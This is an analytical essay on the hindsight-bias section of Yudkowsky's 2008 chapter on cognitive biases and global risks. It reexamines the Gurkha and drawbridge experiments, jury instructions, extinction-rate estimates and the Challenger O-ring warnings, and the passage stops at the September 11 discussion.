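# Hindsight bias in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgement of Global Risks"

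## What is the chapter about, and why does it start with what people remember?

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* surveys experimental psychology for people who assess the risk of very large disasters. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it as chapter 5 of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic edited for Oxford University Press. The book has 22 chapters by 25 authors, on dangers from asteroids to nuclear terrorism, according to a review by Baum (2009). The editors' rough threshold for a global catastrophe is ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage. Yudkowsky's chapter belongs to an early group on how people can go wrong when assessing any of these dangers.

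At the time, Yudkowsky was a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that supported research on the long-term problems of AI. He also wrote the book's chapter on AI. In June 2006 he sent drafts of both chapters to several mailing lists, and in his covering email, *Two draft papers* (2006), he advised anyone reading both to begin with the one on biases. A later draft, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (August 2006), includes a passage, absent from the printed chapter, in which he recalls discovering the field by accident through a casual online description of an experiment on overconfidence. He found the result so hard to believe that he wrote to the author to ask whether it was real. He thought somebody should have warned him that a student of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic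 damage to humanity's future) needs to know such things.

Yudkowsky justifies studying biases by arguing that few people would prefer to destroy the world, since even a ruthless company or government needs a world in which to pursue its ends. If somebody does destroy the Earth, he concludes, it will probably be by mistake. He offers no data for this, and the last five chapters of the same book deal with hostile acts. But a hostile act can also involve a mistake, as when a government starts a nuclear war in order to win it and causes a famine it did not foresee. So a committee on, say, a possible physics disaster needs both physicists and someone who knows how human judgement errs. Yudkowsky would rather have both skills in one person, because he doubts that a scholar of biases who cannot read the equations could check the work of physicists who know nothing of biases.

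The knowledge he has in mind comes from the heuristics and biases programme, a line of research in cognitive psychology that Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others pioneered. A heuristic is a quick method of judgement that usually gives a good answer, and a bias is a systematic error it produces. Averaging many people's guesses may cancel out scattered errors, but adding more people doesn't correct errors that all lean the same way. The pattern of the errors also lets psychologists work out which heuristic people are using.

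The chapter covers, in order, availability, hindsight bias, black swans (rare events with very large effects that people didn't expect from past experience), the conjunction fallacy (judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts), confirmation bias (seeking evidence that fits what one already believes), anchoring (staying too close to a number one has just heard), the affect heuristic (judging risks by a general good or bad feeling), scope neglect (valuing a harm almost the same even when it is many times larger or smaller), overconfidence, and bystander apathy (onlookers failing to act when there are many of them). Hindsight bias comes second and gets about a page, with a war of 1814 and a flood at a drawbridge as examples.

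Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to judge it more predictable than people without that knowledge did. Experimenters measure it by comparing the probability estimates of a foresight group, who aren't told the outcome, with those of a hindsight group, who are told it first.

Yudkowsky does not explain why availability comes first, but the order makes sense. People looking back on a disaster can remember only the outcome that happened. Hindsight bias is therefore easier to understand after seeing how readily people judge how common something is by what they remember.

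### Judging by what comes to mind

Availability means judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The chapter introduces it with a question from work that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1973. If a word of three or more letters is picked at random from a page of English, is R more likely to be its first letter, as in "rope", or its third, as in "park"? Most people say the first. R is more common as the third letter, but people judge by ease of recall, and words that begin with R are much easier to recall.

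The letter example is neat but limited, because the question alone cannot show whether people relied on availability or on a mistaken rule. Someone who believed that consonants are more common at the start of words would give the same wrong answer without recalling any words. Yudkowsky assures sceptical readers that researchers have tried the obvious variations on the experiments he cites and found the results robust. But he is describing the whole field, and he cites no replication of the letter result in his section on availability.

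The evidence on causes of death is closer to Yudkowsky's subject. In 1978, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to judge how often various things kill. People knew roughly which causes were common and which were rare, but they greatly overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. Part of this can be explained without memory, because anyone who is unsure of a number and guesses towards the middle of the range will make both errors. The specific mistakes are harder to explain that way. People judged that accidents killed as many as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many, and they ranked homicide above diabetes and stomach cancer.

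Combs and Slovic followed this up in 1979 by counting the deaths that two newspapers reported. The errors in people's judgements correlated with the papers' selective coverage at .85 and .89, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. These high correlations fit the idea that people estimate from the examples they have met, and that newspapers report an unrepresentative sample of deaths. They do not prove it, because editors and readers may both find a murder more gripping than a case of diabetes, and the correlation would then appear even if nobody learned anything from the papers.

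People were also confident in these judgements. In another study, which Yudkowsky discusses in his section on overconfidence, subjects said which of two causes of death was more frequent and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. Almost a third of the subjects gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicides outnumber suicides, which is false.

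### Floods

In the examples so far, availability makes people overrate dramatic dangers. The flood studies, on which the argument about catastrophes mainly rests, show people underrating danger instead. People on flood plains refuse to buy flood insurance even when it is subsidized far below its fair price. Kates, who studied how they see the hazard, suggested in 1962 that they cannot picture a flood that has never occurred, and called them "very much prisoners of their experience". They seemed to worry only about losses no greater than those from floods they had lived through.

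Burton, Kates and White added in 1978 that dams and levees can make matters worse. A levee stops small floods, so people behind it feel safe and take fewer precautions. The rare flood that gets through then causes far more damage, and average yearly damage rises. For example, a hypothetical town that suffers a million dollars of flood damage every ten years loses an average of 100,000 dollars a year. If a levee cuts the floods to one a century, but that flood destroys 20 million dollars' worth of buildings, the average loss doubles to 200,000 dollars a year.

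But a rise in damage does not by itself show that anyone misjudged the risk. Land behind a levee is worth more, and a town might build there knowing the risk because the gains exceed the expected losses. Evidence for a false sense of security has to come more from what residents believe and how they prepare, as in Kates's work, than from damage totals.

Yudkowsky concludes from this that most people do not extrapolate from small hazards to large ones, and instead treat the small hazards they know as an upper bound. (The August 2006 draft said "people" rather than "most people".) He says that a society that has eliminated minor floods will ignore major ones, and that a society that still has minor floods will guard only against those. Both claims are believable, but together they imply that a society will prepare too little whatever it has experienced, so it is hard to see what experience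 would count against the rule.

### The extinction that has not happened

Yudkowsky then applies this to the chapter's main subject, writing that risks of human extinction "may tend to be underestimated" because humanity has never encountered an extinction event. A footnote that is not in the 2006 draft credits Cirkovic with the example of a possible near miss, the eruption of the Toba supervolcano more than 70,000 years ago. Some genetic evidence suggests that it left only a few thousand people alive. However, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report that more recent evidence makes a near-extinction at Toba unlikely.

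The step from floods to extinction is a guess by analogy, and the words "may tend to" fairly reflect that. An engineer can work out that a river is capable of worse floods than residents have seen, which provides a standard for judging the residents' estimates. Nobody has such a standard for extinction, so nobody can show that people's estimates are too low by comparing them with the truth. Yudkowsky notes at the end of the chapter that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk.

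It is also not obvious that availability lowers the estimate. In his section on anchoring, Yudkowsky complains that reporters treat the *Terminator* films as historical precedent. Anyone who has watched a dozen films about the end of the world can easily recall examples, and the study of causes of death suggests that people overestimate rare dangers that are vivid and widely reported.

Still, anyone who does think extinction improbable because it has never happened may be reasoning well. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the length of human survival to estimate the risk. If the chance of extinction is the same every year, at a rate μ, then the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. They conclude that the yearly risk from all natural causes is almost certainly below 1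 in 14,000, because at that rate the chance of surviving so long would be about one in a million. The risk is probably also below 1 in 87,000, a rate at which the chance would be about one in ten. If one counts from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the probable ceiling drops to 1 in 870,000.

The book's editors, Bostrom and Cirkovic, answered this kind of argument before anyone put it so exactly. They write in their introduction that we can't infer that a disaster is improbable from the fact that it has never occurred, because people are bound to find themselves on a planet that has not yet had one, whether such disasters are common or rare. Cirkovic works this out in chapter 6. If P is the probability that a catastrophe strikes in some stretch of the past, and Q is the probability that humans survive it, then the probability that someone alive today will find the catastrophe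 in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ), which is never more than P. (His text introduces Q as the chance of extinction, but the algebra only works if it is the chance of survival.) If P is one half and Q is one tenth, the catastrophe strikes in half of all histories, but survivors find it in only one in eleven of theirs. If Q is zero, they never find it, however large P is.

The algebra is right, but it weakens the evidence from the survival record less than one might expect. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the ability to study one's own past as arising at random, then worked out what survivors would see. If extinction usually came fast, the few lineages that developed science would mostly have done so unusually early, so they would see a short history behind them, not the long one humans see. In the simplest version of the model, the selection effect raises the upper limit on the extinction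 rate by less than a factor of two. The argument fails only if science needs a long and nearly fixed time to develop, with almost no chance of arriving early. The team find that implausible, because modern behaviour appears in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before it spread through Europe and western Asia. Their upper limit also agrees with the extinction rates of other mammals, a record much less open to this bias. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and rejects the claim that unobservable catastrophes bias estimates from the historical record at all.

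The ages of planets are another source of evidence about events that would sterilise a whole region of space. Earth formed late among planets of its kind, and if such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets older than Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used this reasoning in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* to estimate that such events happen no more than about once in a billion years.

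New technologies are a much bigger problem for the objection. The ceiling applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. The record for nuclear weapons starts in 1945. With 81 years in the same formula, the one-in-ten standard excludes only rates above roughly 1 in 35 a year, which offers little reassurance. People in this position do resemble the family behind the levee, whose dry decades have taught them little about the flood that would overtop it. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. By the team's rough calculation, if one such war in a thousand ended in extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious ceiling for all natural causes.

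Even natural hazards may be more dangerous now than they were in the past. A minor asteroid impact could be mistaken for a nuclear attack and provoke retaliation, and a disease that would once have died out locally can spread through air travel. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins repeat Baum's warning that the survival record of *Homo* doesn't account for the fragility of the systems modern people depend on. But these changes can justify only a limited increase in estimates of the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied the danger at least fourteenfold.

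## How good are the experiments on hindsight that the chapter cites?

Yudkowsky's page on hindsight bias relies on two experiments. In the first, students read a short account of a war they knew nothing about, the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. They estimated the probability of four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. The foresight group read only the account. Four hindsight groups also read a sentence that gave one of the endings as the true one, with a different ending for each group. The British won, so three of these groups were told something false. Yudkowsky writes that each hindsight group gave the ending it was told a substantially higher probability than any other group did.

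Yudkowsky mistakenly credits the Gurkha experiment to a 1975 paper by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth. That paper reports a different study. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the USSR, people estimated how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao, and up to six months later they tried to remember their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had. The Gurkha experiment is in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which Fischhoff published alone the same year. Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Hindsight bias*, which has much the same text as the chapter, contains the same error. A reader, Sebastian Hagen, commented on the post that he had searched the cited paper for "Gurkha" and found nothing, and replies from other readers led to the right paper.

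A wrong reference would matter little if the description were right, but the description runs two experiments together. In Experiment 1, Fischhoff asked what the probability of each ending was, in the light of the passage. In Experiment 2, he asked a new set of students, all of whom had heard of an ending, to answer as they would have if they had not known it. These are the average probabilities for the Gurkha war, in per cent:

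| Ending | Exp. 1: foresight group | Exp. 1: group that heard of this ending | Exp. 2: foresight group | Exp. 2: group that heard of this ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 | 29.4 | 29.8 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 | 23.5 | 21.7 |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 | 34.7 | 31.9 |
| Stalemate, settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 | 12.4 | 21.2 |

Yudkowsky says the students were asked what they "would have predicted", which fits Experiment 2, but the result he reports is from Experiment 1. This matters because Experiment 1 alone doesn't show an error. As Fischhoff concedes, someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about how such wars go, and may sensibly raise their estimate. Experiment 2 dealt with this problem by asking people to ignore the outcome, and the effect for the Gurkha war nearly vanished, with an average rise of about 1 point instead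 of 18. Students who had heard of a Gurkha victory even gave a British victory a higher probability (38%) than students who had heard of a British victory did (30%).

Fischhoff attributes the weak result to sampling error, which is reasonable with groups of 15 to 20 people. He also used three other stories, one about a near-riot in Atlanta and two about patients in therapy. Across all four stories, the hindsight groups gave a higher probability to the ending they had been told in 13 of 16 cases, and the average difference was 9.2 points. The general finding is therefore sounder than the example Yudkowsky chose.

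Replications of Experiment 2 have had conflicting results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated it with 890 people and found a clear bias, with an average d of 0.60. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. At 0.60, the average person in hindsight gives a higher estimate than about 73% of people in foresight. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, they got a d of 0.12. They print a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which can't be right, because 0.12 should lie near the middle of it. If the upper end is correct, the lower end should be about −0.13, and the data would be compatible with no bias.

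The replication atlas of FORRT, a network that promotes open research, lists a second failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, but it may not be separate from the first. Both studies tested for a link with symptoms of depression, and they report the main result in almost the same sentence. Seda and colleagues also write that Fischhoff's study had only one published replication. Neither record confirms that the two studies share data, but it would be unwise to count them as independent.

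The wider literature supports hindsight bias but suggests that the effect is not very large. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found a small overall effect, a correlation of .17 (equivalent to a d of about 0.35). In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) found an average d of 0.39 across 95 studies. Only 12 of those studies were unpublished, so the true average may well be lower if journals preferred positive results, and the analysis is now 22 years old. Yudkowsky's definition says that people who know the outcome give a "much higher" estimate of its predictability, but "somewhat higher" would be closer to the evidence.

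### The drawbridge

The second experiment is closer to the chapter's subject, because participants had to decide whether a precaution against a disaster was worth its cost. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) moved the situation from a well-known 1964 American case to Duluth. The city has built a drawbridge over a river that usually freezes from December to April. No ships pass in those months, so the city has to decide whether to pay an operator to stay there through the winter and raise the bridge if ice or debris begins to dam the water.

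The participants, 76 Stanford undergraduates, each listened to a tape of about 30 minutes, with slides, on which actors played six witnesses. A meteorologist testified that the river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never reached the height of the new bridge. An engineer warned that ice, debris or loose boats could get stuck under the bridge, and recommended hiring the operator. The chairman of the engineer's commission called him overzealous. One dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in winter in ten years. A retired inspector thought it had happened four or five times in 40 years but could not recall a specific occasion.

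An operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1,000,000 of damage. Under a rule that the American judge Learned Hand formulated, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. With these figures, omitting the operator was negligent if the yearly probability of a preventable flood was above 10%, so the participants only had to decide whether it was.

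The foresight group heard a tape of a hearing of the city's planning committee, which had not yet decided. The hindsight group heard a tape of a civil trial. The city had not hired anyone, and in the bridge's first winter a barge and chunks of ice had lodged under it, and the river had flooded a bakery, whose owner was suing. A third group heard the same trial with extra instructions. The judge began by asking these jurors to consider how events could have turned out differently. The defence lawyer asked them to imagine that there had been no flood. At the end, the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of all the ways things might have gone otherwise.

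In foresight, 6 of 25 participants (24%) would have hired the operator. In hindsight, 15 of 26 (57.7%) held the city liable for not hiring one, as did 14 of 25 (56%) of those given the extra instructions. Yudkowsky gives 57% for the hindsight group without those instructions, but that is the result for both hindsight groups combined. The gap between foresight and ordinary hindsight is 34 points. Because the groups were small, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 8 to 59 points, so the experiment provides decent evidence that the gap exists but little evidence of its size.

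The 10% threshold also makes the gap look larger than the change in people's estimates. Kamin and Rachlinski report average probabilities separately for people who would hire the operator or hold the city liable and people who would not. Weighting these by the number of people in each group gives an overall average of about 9% in foresight and 13% in hindsight. This four-point shift reversed the majority because the threshold lay between the two averages. If the operator had cost $300,000, the same shift might have changed few verdicts.

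The estimates may not have produced the verdicts. Kamin and Rachlinski admit that some participants may have decided on liability first and then picked a number on the matching side of 10%. Fourteen people answered 5% and eleven answered 15%. Among those who ruled against the city or wanted the operator, the average estimate was 16% in foresight and 18% in hindsight. Among the rest, it was about 7% in both. Kamin and Rachlinski still think that hindsight drove the decision.

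The difference between the two settings is a more serious problem. A planning committee estimates a danger, while a jury decides whom to blame, and jurors may sympathize more with a baker who was flooded than committee members do with a hypothetical one. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the witnesses gave the same evidence in both settings and that the instructions tied both decisions to the same probability. But they changed the setting and the knowledge of the flood together, so they cannot separate the two effects. They also tested individuals instead of deliberating juries, and left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff has to prove the case, which may have made the effect larger than it would be in court.

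Another experiment makes it less likely that the result is limited to Stanford students. Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, showed people eligible for jury service a videotape about a railroad. Some judged whether the railroad should obey an order to stop running trains on a section of track declared hazardous, and others judged whether it was liable for punitive damages after an accident there. Almost every measure differed strongly between foresight and hindsight. Raising the damage from $240,000 to $24 million made no difference to any measure.

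Neither experiment shows which group was right. Nobody knows the true chance of a flood at an imaginary bridge, and Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the foresight group may have been the biased one, assuming that "what has not happened will not happen", as the flood-plain residents Kates studied seemed to do. If so, the trial jurors could have been nearer the truth about the danger and still unfair to the city, because the legal test is what looked reasonable before the flood.

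### Can a judge warn the jury?

Yudkowsky draws a practical conclusion from the third group: "Judges cannot simply instruct juries to avoid hindsight bias". The evidence he gives is that 57% and 56% are nearly the same. But a small difference between small groups is compatible with a large real effect. The standard error of the difference between 57.7% and 56% is

√(0.577 × 0.423/26 + 0.56 × 0.44/25) ≈ 0.139,

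and 1.96 times that is about 27 points. The instructions may therefore have reduced findings of liability by as much as 29 points, or increased them by as much as 25. A reduction of 29 points would have removed most of the 34-point gap. To have a four in five chance of detecting instructions that halved the gap, Kamin and Rachlinski would have needed about 130 people in each group.

Another part of the same experiment supports his conclusion better. The judge told all the jurors, including those in the ordinary hindsight group, to assess the probability on the information available when the city made its decision, "not as of now". This already instructed them to disregard the flood, but they were still much harsher than the planning committee.

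Later attempts to reduce hindsight bias have had mixed results. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, quotes two instructions that Clarkson and colleagues tested in 2002 in a mock case against an auditor. The first, which defined hindsight bias and mentioned that researchers had found it in jurors, had no effect. The second worked; it added that the auditor could not have known how things would turn out, and that using such information against him was "certainly inappropriate and unfair". Conklin also describes an instruction for patent cases that failed, and a study in which practising state judges considered alternative outcomes but judged no differently.

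Conklin proposed giving the warning before the facts, on the theory that by the end of a trial it is too late. In the drawbridge experiment, the first of the extra instructions came before the witnesses but after the judge had described the flood. Conklin recruited 132 people online and gave each of them a short case about either a prank that ended in a heart attack or a political rally that led to two killings. Half first read a warning that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of things they know have happened. Those who read the warning put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, and the others put it at 56.0%.

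This is encouraging, but Conklin had no foresight group. The warning all but told people that their first number would be too high, and anyone who took the hint would give a lower one, even if they had not recovered the view of someone who did not know the outcome. Without estimates from people who did not know it, we can't tell whether 41.9% is about right, still too high, or too low.

People can adjust their estimates when it is clear what they are being asked. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first answered under hindsight instructions rated the actual outcome 59% likely on average. When the same people then answered under foresight instructions, they rated it 49% likely, a drop as large as the usual bias. Some of the measured bias may therefore come from people answering a different question from the one intended,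 which they could try to correct. However, asking the same people twice suggests to them that they should change their answer.

Fischhoff is less hopeful. In a retrospective on his 1975 paper, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people reconstruct past perspectives might. In the successful experiments that Kamin and Rachlinski list, participants had to state reasons why things could have gone otherwise, whereas their own jurors only had to think about it. They suggest a verdict form on which jurors write out alternatives, but Conklin doubts that a court would allow a written exercise. Yudkowsky is probably right that a simple warning doesn't work, but the drawbridge experiment was far too small to show it, and it is too early to say that no instruction can work.

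Having a professional judge decide does not seem to prevent hindsight bias. In *When Being Wise After the Event Results in Injustice*, Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) gave 84 German judges a criminal case either with or without its outcome. Those who knew the outcome thought it more foreseeable and more often found negligence, and a statistical analysis suggested that seeing the outcome as more foreseeable led them to find negligence. The two groups did not differ when asked whether some harm in general was foreseeable, perhaps because they imagined different harms. The judges were young, 31 on average, and earlier studies of judges had given mixed results. Oeberst and Goeckenjan also argue that hindsight bias comes from effortful reasoning about causes, not from a quick heuristic. If they are right, telling a judge or jury to think harder could increase the bias.

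### When the outcome is evidence

Yudkowsky cites "Sanchiro, 2003" for the claim that hindsight bias matters in law. The author's name is Chris Sanchirico, and his article, *Finding Error*, largely criticizes how legal scholars use the bias. It also credits the Gurkha experiment to the right paper. Sanchirico accepts that it is irrational to let an outcome change your view of what you would have predicted without it, but he distinguishes this from judging what somebody else knew. If the defendant was in a position to know the danger, and cannot or will not now reveal everything he knew, the accident is a clue to what he knew.

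The argument has two steps. An accident is more likely where the danger is high, so learning that one happened should raise a juror's estimate of the danger. And if people in the defendant's position tend to know how dangerous their situation is, the juror should also raise their estimate of how much danger this defendant believed there was.

Suppose a juror is sure that the city knew the yearly risk of a flood at its bridge, but does not know what the city knew. She thinks it equally likely that the figure was 2% or 12%, so her average is 7%, below the threshold. Then she learns that there was a flood in the first winter. A flood is six times as likely at 12% as at 2%, so by Bayes's rule the probability that the city knew of a 12% risk becomes

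(0.5 × 0.12) / (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 6/7.

Her average rises to 6/7 × 12% + 1/7 × 2%, or about 10.6%, which is above the threshold. She has gone from undecided to 86% sure that the city was negligent, without any bias.

The result holds only if the city knew whether the risk was 2% or 12%. If the city was as uncertain as the juror, and also thought the two figures equally likely, then its estimate before the winter was 7%, and a later flood doesn't change that. The juror may now believe that the bridge was dangerous, but she has no reason to think the city knew it. The inference also fails if the trial brings out everything the city knew, because the flood then gives her no further evidence of what that was.

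Sanchirico applies this to the drawbridge. The city had built the bridge and run it for months, so a juror could reasonably suppose that it knew more than came out in court about what might get caught underneath. The instruction to use only the information then available limits this defence, because it barred jurors from raising their own estimate of the danger on account of the flood. They could still use the flood to guess at something the city knew and had not disclosed, but the tape gave them little cause to suspect that, since the engineer's memorandum warning of exactly this kind of flood was in evidence and the city had never run the bridge through a winter. Some jurors may have reasoned as Sanchirico describes, but they seem unlikely to account for most of the gap. The size of the gap does not rule out that they do, because the legitimate rise in the example, from 7% to 10.6%, is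 about as large as the one in the experiment.

Sanchirico proposes a way to measure the two effects separately. One urn holds 75 red balls and 25 black, another holds the reverse, and the experimenter picks one by tossing a coin. One group privately sees a ball drawn from that urn and put back. Then both groups see a second ball drawn, which is red. The group that didn't see the first ball should raise its probability that the first ball was red from 50% to 62.5%, and only a rise beyond that would be bias. He adds that if real jurors make too little use of such clues, hindsight bias may partly correct their verdicts, and a warning that removed the bias would make those verdicts worse.

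## Does hindsight hide what it costs to prevent a catastrophe?

The experiments on hindsight measure how probable an outcome looks. Yudkowsky uses them to support a claim about cost, writing that in hindsight "we vastly underestimate the cost of preventing catastrophe". His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 with seven people aboard. An O-ring, a rubber ring that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, had lost its flexibility in the cold. There had been warning signs, but nobody knew beforehand which one would matter. To prevent the accident, Yudkowsky argues, NASA would have had to attend to every warning that seemed as severe as the one about the O-rings. Afterwards, it looked as if NASA need only have fixed the O-rings.

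None of the experiments Yudkowsky cites tests whether hindsight hides the cost of prevention. The drawbridge jurors heard the cost of the precaution in evidence and did not have to estimate it. A direct test would be easy to design. Two groups could read the same file of twenty warnings, with only one group learning which warning came true, and both could then estimate what it would have cost to prevent the disaster. Without such a test, the claim depends on reasoning and cases.

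Suppose there are N equally alarming warnings, acting on each one costs c, and exactly one of them will lead to a loss L if ignored. Someone deciding in advance can't tell which warning is the real one, so they have to compare L with N × c, the cost of acting on all of them. In hindsight, people see only the one warning and compare L with c.

Suppose acting on each warning costs c = $1 million and the catastrophe would cause a loss of L = $50 million. In hindsight, it seems that spending $1 million would have saved $50 million. If there were 20 warnings, the true cost of prevention was $20 million, which was still less than the loss. If there were 100, it was $100 million, or twice the loss. Someone looking back badly underestimates the cost in both cases, but is wrong about whether prevention was worthwhile only when there were 100 warnings. The break-even point is L/c, or 50 warnings.

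So the argument shows that prevention costs more than it seems to, but not that it costs too much. The chapter claims only this, and the 2007 post *Hindsight Bias* adds that prevention "could have been done", though at a much higher price than fixing the O-rings. In a comment under the post, however, Yudkowsky called following up every equally severe warning "prohibitively expensive". He would have needed figures for N, c and L to support that claim.

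"Attending to" a warning also doesn't have to mean paying for a full repair. If a $100,000 test could reliably show whether a warning was real, an agency could test all 100 for $10 million and then fix the real problem for $1 million. Actual tests are sometimes wrong, but the cost of prevention still depends on how well people can tell real warnings from false ones, and Yudkowsky assumes that they can't.

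For the disasters the book is about, L is so large that N matters much less. At the editors' threshold of ten trillion dollars, it would be worth acting on up to 10,000 warnings to prevent one catastrophe if acting on each one cost a billion dollars.

### Was the O-ring warning one among many?

NASA graded the shuttle's parts by the worst that could happen if they failed. Before the accident, 2,369 items were in the two gravest categories. Failure of an item in either category could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew, though in one category only if the backup failed too. On earlier flights, there had been 56 failures of the gravest kind on the orbiter, the winged craft that carries the crew, and none had led to the worst case. If NASA had waited to fly until it had redesigned every part that could destroy the shuttle, the shuttle might never have flown.

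But the grades recorded how bad a failure would be, not how likely it was, so the 2,369 grave items were not equally alarming warnings. To estimate N, we need to know how many parts had a history like the O-rings'.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) sets out that history. Two O-rings, the second a backup, sealed each joint between the segments of a booster. A 1977 test showed that pressure opened the joint slightly instead of closing it as intended. In a 1979 memo, NASA engineers called the position of the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, "completely unacceptable". In December 1982 NASA accepted that the backup might not work and moved the joint to the most serious category. Three months later it waived the safety rule that the joint no longer met. The official who signed the waiver recalled that people thought the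 booster "probably one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. Yudkowsky's description fits events fairly well up to this point.

It fits much less well by 1985. Hot gas had damaged the O-rings in these joints on only one of the first nine flights, but it did so on more than half of the flights from the tenth on. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that the main ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, had never sealed. The gas had eaten 0.171 inches into it, when they had expected 0.070 at most. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, which is supposed to stop flights until engineers have solved a problem or shown that it will not recur. He then waived it for every flight that followed. In July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice-president in writing that a failure in one of the joints between segments would be "a catastrophe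 of the highest order".

The night before the launch, the forecast for the morning was 26°F, and no shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting. Boisjoly writes in *Telecon Meeting* that he opposed the launch because of the damage he had seen when he inspected the boosters from the previous coldest launch. But when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't, and somebody pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. NASA's managers objected to the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

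That evening the managers compared temperatures only for the flights with damage, and among those the cold seemed to make no difference. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. Of 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, three had damage in the joints between segments, and so did all four flights at 63°F or colder. (One of the 20 should not count, because its boosters were lost at sea and nobody could inspect them.) If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was

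C(7,4) / C(23,4) = 35 / 8,855,

or about 1 in 250.

Hindsight could have influenced this calculation too. Investigators looked at temperature because they knew that a launch on a freezing morning had ended in disaster, and anyone who checks enough possible causes will find a striking pattern by chance. But Thiokol had already named cold as a factor in February 1985, almost a year before the accident.

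The Commission did not work out how many other parts had a comparable history, and its members knew the outcome when they called the trend in the damage easy to recognize "in retrospect". We can roughly estimate that number, N, from what NASA did after the accident. Various groups within the agency listed items they thought needed attention. Managers chose 90 of these for redesign, testing or analysis before the next flight, and the list of mandatory changes later grew to 159. Most were longstanding concerns raised before *Challenger* flew. This suggests that N was closer to a hundred than to two thousand. Even a hundred is probably too high, because problems get onto a list more easily when the fleet is already grounded, and engineers are unlikely to have asked for a launch delay over many of these items.

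On the evening before the launch, acting on the warning meant only waiting for warmer weather. But an investigator later quoted Mulloy as objecting that NASA wouldn't be able to launch until April. He was considering the burden of a general rule, as Yudkowsky says one should, but a minimum temperature for one type of seal is far less demanding than a rule of attending to every warning.

Yudkowsky's test also depends on who is judging how severe a warning "seemed". In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls what happened the "normalization of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarizes her account as saying that people at NASA gradually came to treat an anomaly as normal, and that poor communication between layers of the administration made this worse. By January 1986 the damage alarmed Boisjoly but looked acceptable to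 the managers above him. The Rogers Commission found that the most senior launch officials didn't know about the launch constraint. NASA already required project offices to report such constraints to the next level up, and following that rule would have cost almost nothing. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that officials who knew all the facts would have launched, though this too is a judgement made in hindsight.

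*Challenger* is therefore a weaker example than it first appears. It shows that an organization with thousands of critical parts can't treat every one as an emergency, but by 1986 the O-rings stood out. Yudkowsky does not treat all criticism after the event as bias. A reader asked him about the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission. Yudkowsky replied that Feynman had done his best to describe a general policy that would have caught every problem of the same level, instead of asking why nobody had fixed the O-rings.

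### The warnings before September 11

The same dispute arose over the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Hindsight Bias*, Yudkowsky recalls thinking shortly afterwards that someone would now find minor intelligence warnings. He was sure officials had received some about al-Qaeda, but thought they had probably received equally minor ones about the mafia, sales of nuclear material and even a Martian invasion.

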